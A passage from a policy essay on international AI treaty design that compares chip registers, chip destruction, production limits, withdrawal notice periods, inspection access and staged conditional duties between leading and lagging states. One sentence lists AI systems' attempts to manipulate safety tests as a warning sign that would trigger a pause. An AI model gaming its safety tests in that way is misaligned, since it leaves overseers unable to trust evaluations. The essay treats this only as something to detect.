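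| Commitment | Dated deliverable | Cost at the start | Inspection open to lagging states | Long reconstitution time | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to negotiate | No | No | No | No | No |
| Company pause | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Training cap | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Chip register | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Chip destruction | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
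| Limit on chip production | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Vote in the governing body | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

A promise to negotiate fails every test of credibility. A leading state gives up almost nothing by talking, no inspector can measure its good faith, and it can quickly walk out. Adding a deadline would help only a little, because a state that misses it can always blame the other side.

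The company pauses of 2026 are slightly easier to believe. OpenAI stopped its training at once, which outsiders could in principle have checked, and it lost something by pausing, though not much. But it set no deadline for delivering a result, no foreign inspector saw any of this, and the company could restart within hours.

A training cap has a clear start date, the day the treaty takes effect. The leading state gives up training runs one at a time, and it can resume them whenever it likes because it still has its chips. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection or a penalty, so inspection is only partly open and no penalty is automatic.

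The chip register has a deadline of 120 days. A leader that registers its chips gives up secrecy that is hard to recover. If it left the treaty, it could stop reporting the same day, but its rivals would still know where its largest data centres were, and moving those would take a long time. The register gets only partial credit for reconstitution because it removes no chips. Inspection is partly open because the agency works for all members but is required to share its full findings only with the United States and China.

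An agreement can set a date and a number for destroying chips, as was done with missiles, and the leader takes the loss at the start. How long the loss lasts depends on chip factories, which could replace half the world's stock in five to nine months if they kept working at the same pace. Under the MIRI draft, certificates of destruction go to its technical agency, but lagging states have no right to watch the destruction. A leader that bought new chips afterwards would face no automatic consequences.

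A limit on chip production has the opposite strengths. The MIRI draft lets the council set one but does not require it to by any date, and the hardwired pause has no schedule for one either. At first the leader loses little, since it keeps all its chips and they become more valuable. But each year under the limit adds to the output that someone would have to make up after a breach, so the reconstitution time grows. Only a few factories need inspectors, though neither plan gives lagging states the right to send them. The countries that supply chip-making machines could punish a breach by refusing to sell more, but they would have to decide to do so.

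That leverage may also fade. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are harder to control than plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the few firms that now dominate the supply chain will not do so permanently. If Chinese factories caught up, a production limit would depend much more on inspections inside China.

A vote takes effect on a known date, but it doesn't constrain the leader until other states outvote it. In the 15-seat version, a majority could order an inspection on a leading state's territory, which is more than any other commitment in the table offers Brazil. A majority could presumably also agree on a penalty, though its members would have to be willing to confront the leader each time. The leader could still leave the body or ignore it.

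Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a vote cannot make up for missing inspections of chip factories, and a slow rebuild matters more than a precise date. The best combination is destruction and a production limit. Destruction imposes an immediate loss on the leader, and the production limit stops it from quickly replacing what it gave up. Neither has an automatic penalty, so a treaty would have to add one.

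### When the limits end

A leading state can also escape a commitment lawfully, by leaving the treaty or by persuading others that its limits are no longer needed. Finke examined how START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties and several agreements on nuclear and biological weapons end. Some have fixed terms, such as START's 15 years. None sets specific conditions for ending its limits once its purpose is achieved. Most of their termination provisions deal with a state that wants to leave early.

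An AI treaty can hardly avoid the question of when to loosen its limits, because many of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe. Finke compares several conditions for raising a training cap, rating how accurately each would track the real danger and how easily everyone could agree that it had been met.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | How a leading state could exploit it |
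|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Prepare to resume training on the day it expires |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Satisfy the wording without removing the danger |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Stage or hide incidents |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Refuse to join, if its membership is required |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important property and verifiability below the preservation of sovereignty. A lagging state might well reverse that order. India, for example, can check for itself whether a set date has passed, but it may not have enough experts of its own to dispute an American claim that alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, has been solved.

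He recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years, or end it. The five-year term gives lagging states a chance to withhold their consent, a chance the majority gave up in 1995. But a leader eager to resume could presumably also reject both the conditions and the extension.

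Withdrawal could come much sooner. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements that he cites. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice. Four months suits a leader that fears a state outside the treaty, but it could be disastrous for a member that has given up its own programme.

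Suppose Arden gives N months' notice, and both Arden and Belmar use the time to prepare. Arden needs A months before it can start a large training run, and Belmar needs B. If both are free to train when the notice ends, Arden's head start is

max(N, B) − max(N, A)

months. Say that Belmar has sold its chips and closed its data centre, and needs 12 months to build a new one, the fastest planned time that Finke gives for a site of about a gigawatt.

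| Notice | Head start if Arden kept its chips | Head start if Arden needs nine months to replace destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | None | None |

If Belmar could match the fastest construction on record, about four months, Finke's notice period would be long enough for construction. But Belmar would also have to buy chips when Arden and everyone else wanted them, and rehire engineers who might have moved abroad. Corin would need many years to build a frontier programme, so no realistic notice period would protect it.

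Long notice also carries a safety risk. If a state outside the treaty were about to build a dangerous system, members might want to respond quickly, and Finke warns that a government with no lawful way to leave may cheat. A treaty could allow four months' notice only when inspectors confirm that an outside state has acquired enough chips to train at the limit, and require at least 12 months in all other cases.

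Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not entirely solve the problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, but they sometimes can after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. If no such state existed, he would recommend omitting the clause.

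### How much the leaders will let others see

Inspections can show that a leader has kept its promise so far, but the leader will want to limit what inspectors learn. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence policy, describes the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev offered three. Each inspection would have provided some assurance but also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

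The same problem is worse for AI. To check that a training run stayed below a ceiling, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory works. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

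War on the Rocks calls for monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. It is uncertain whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for verification technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors could check that chips in groups of 128 have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. The inspectors would have to see the cables and monitor the equipment, but they would not have to read any code.

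Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other, which is a different question from how India could check them both. Each country's inspectors would have good reason to report the other's cheating, but little reason to report an exception that both governments wanted. If India fears a private arrangement between Washington and Beijing, more American and Chinese inspectors will not reassure it.

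India would find it hard to get the same access as the two leaders, because it has few frontier secrets to offer in exchange and every additional government that sees a secret can leak it. But some evidence is much less sensitive. An Indian observer could watch chips being shredded, for example, because this reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models. Lagging states could also choose which serial numbers the inspectors check in a data centre. They would learn only whether those chips were there, but the leaders could not prepare the sample in advance.

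### Duties that wait for the leaders

A treaty can create the missing penalty by making latecomers' duties depend on what the leaders do. Under a starting condition, latecomers owe nothing until inspectors certify the leaders' cuts. Under a lapsing condition, latecomers' duties begin at signature but end if the leaders miss a deadline.

These conditions put the risk on different states. Suppose Arden has a million chips and must destroy half of them within a year, while Belmar plans a training run ten times larger than its last. With a starting condition, Belmar can carry out that run while it waits, and Arden may end up with fewer chips and a stronger rival. With a lapsing condition, Belmar cancels the run immediately and loses a year if Arden then keeps its chips.

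Schelling suggests a way to reduce both risks. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, whoever pays first may be cheated. If they divide the money into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one small payment. Arden could likewise destroy 125,000 chips every three months, and Belmar could accept the ceiling for three months at a time. If Arden stopped, Belmar would lose three months instead of a year.

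Small steps work only if no single step matters too much. Fearon similarly found that if states can trade land in small enough pieces, this particular commitment problem need not lead to war. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI normally rises gradually, unlike that of a first nuclear weapon, but accepts that superintelligence might be an exception. If one training run were enough to give Arden a permanent advantage over Belmar, Arden could gain it in the three months between certificates.

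The conditions also have to be easy to check. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause. Examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in computing. The last is the easiest to turn into an automatic rule, because inspectors can count chips. Schelling notes that a bargain may have to refer to something observable even when that is not what the parties care about.

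Somebody also has to sign the certificates. Arden could approve its own cuts if it controlled the inspectors, and Belmar could postpone its own duties indefinitely if it could refuse to sign. A mixed panel could decide by majority instead, and any cut it had not certified by the deadline would count as missed.

A serious safety objection is that if any developer could cause a catastrophe, it makes little sense to let Belmar train a dangerous model because Arden was late in destroying its chips. If Arden broke its promise, a lapsing condition could lead Belmar to join the race too. States without nuclear weapons face the same difficulty with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

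Some duties are more dangerous to delay than others, so they need not all start at once. Every state could begin with the lighter ones, such as registering its chips and giving notice of large training runs. The ceiling could also apply to everyone from the first day, with latecomers bound for short, renewable terms. The more burdensome duties could start after the leader had made its cuts. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries extra time to comply.

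| Stage | Arden | Belmar and Corin |
|---|---|---|
| At signature | Accepts the ceiling and registers its chips | Register their chips and accept the ceiling for three months |
| Each quarter for a year | Destroys 125,000 chips | Renew the ceiling for three months once the panel certifies the cut |
| After the fourth cut | Stays at 500,000 chips | Accept the ceiling for the full term, limits on research and the closure of small sites |

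The first penalties for a missed cut could also be ones that don't add to the danger. Arden might forfeit a deposit to the lagging states, lose its veto, or lose its right to buy replacement chips until it made the cut. Belmar's ceiling would lapse only if Arden missed a second deadline. Corin would probably rather have the deposit than a lifted ceiling, since it could not afford a training run near the ceiling.

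Someone who thinks the next large training run could be catastrophic will still think it too dangerous to release Belmar from the ceiling after a second missed date. In that case the ceiling could not be conditional at all, and Belmar would need its assurance before signing. Arden could provide some of that assurance by destroying its first 125,000 chips in front of Belmar's inspectors before the treaty opened for signature.
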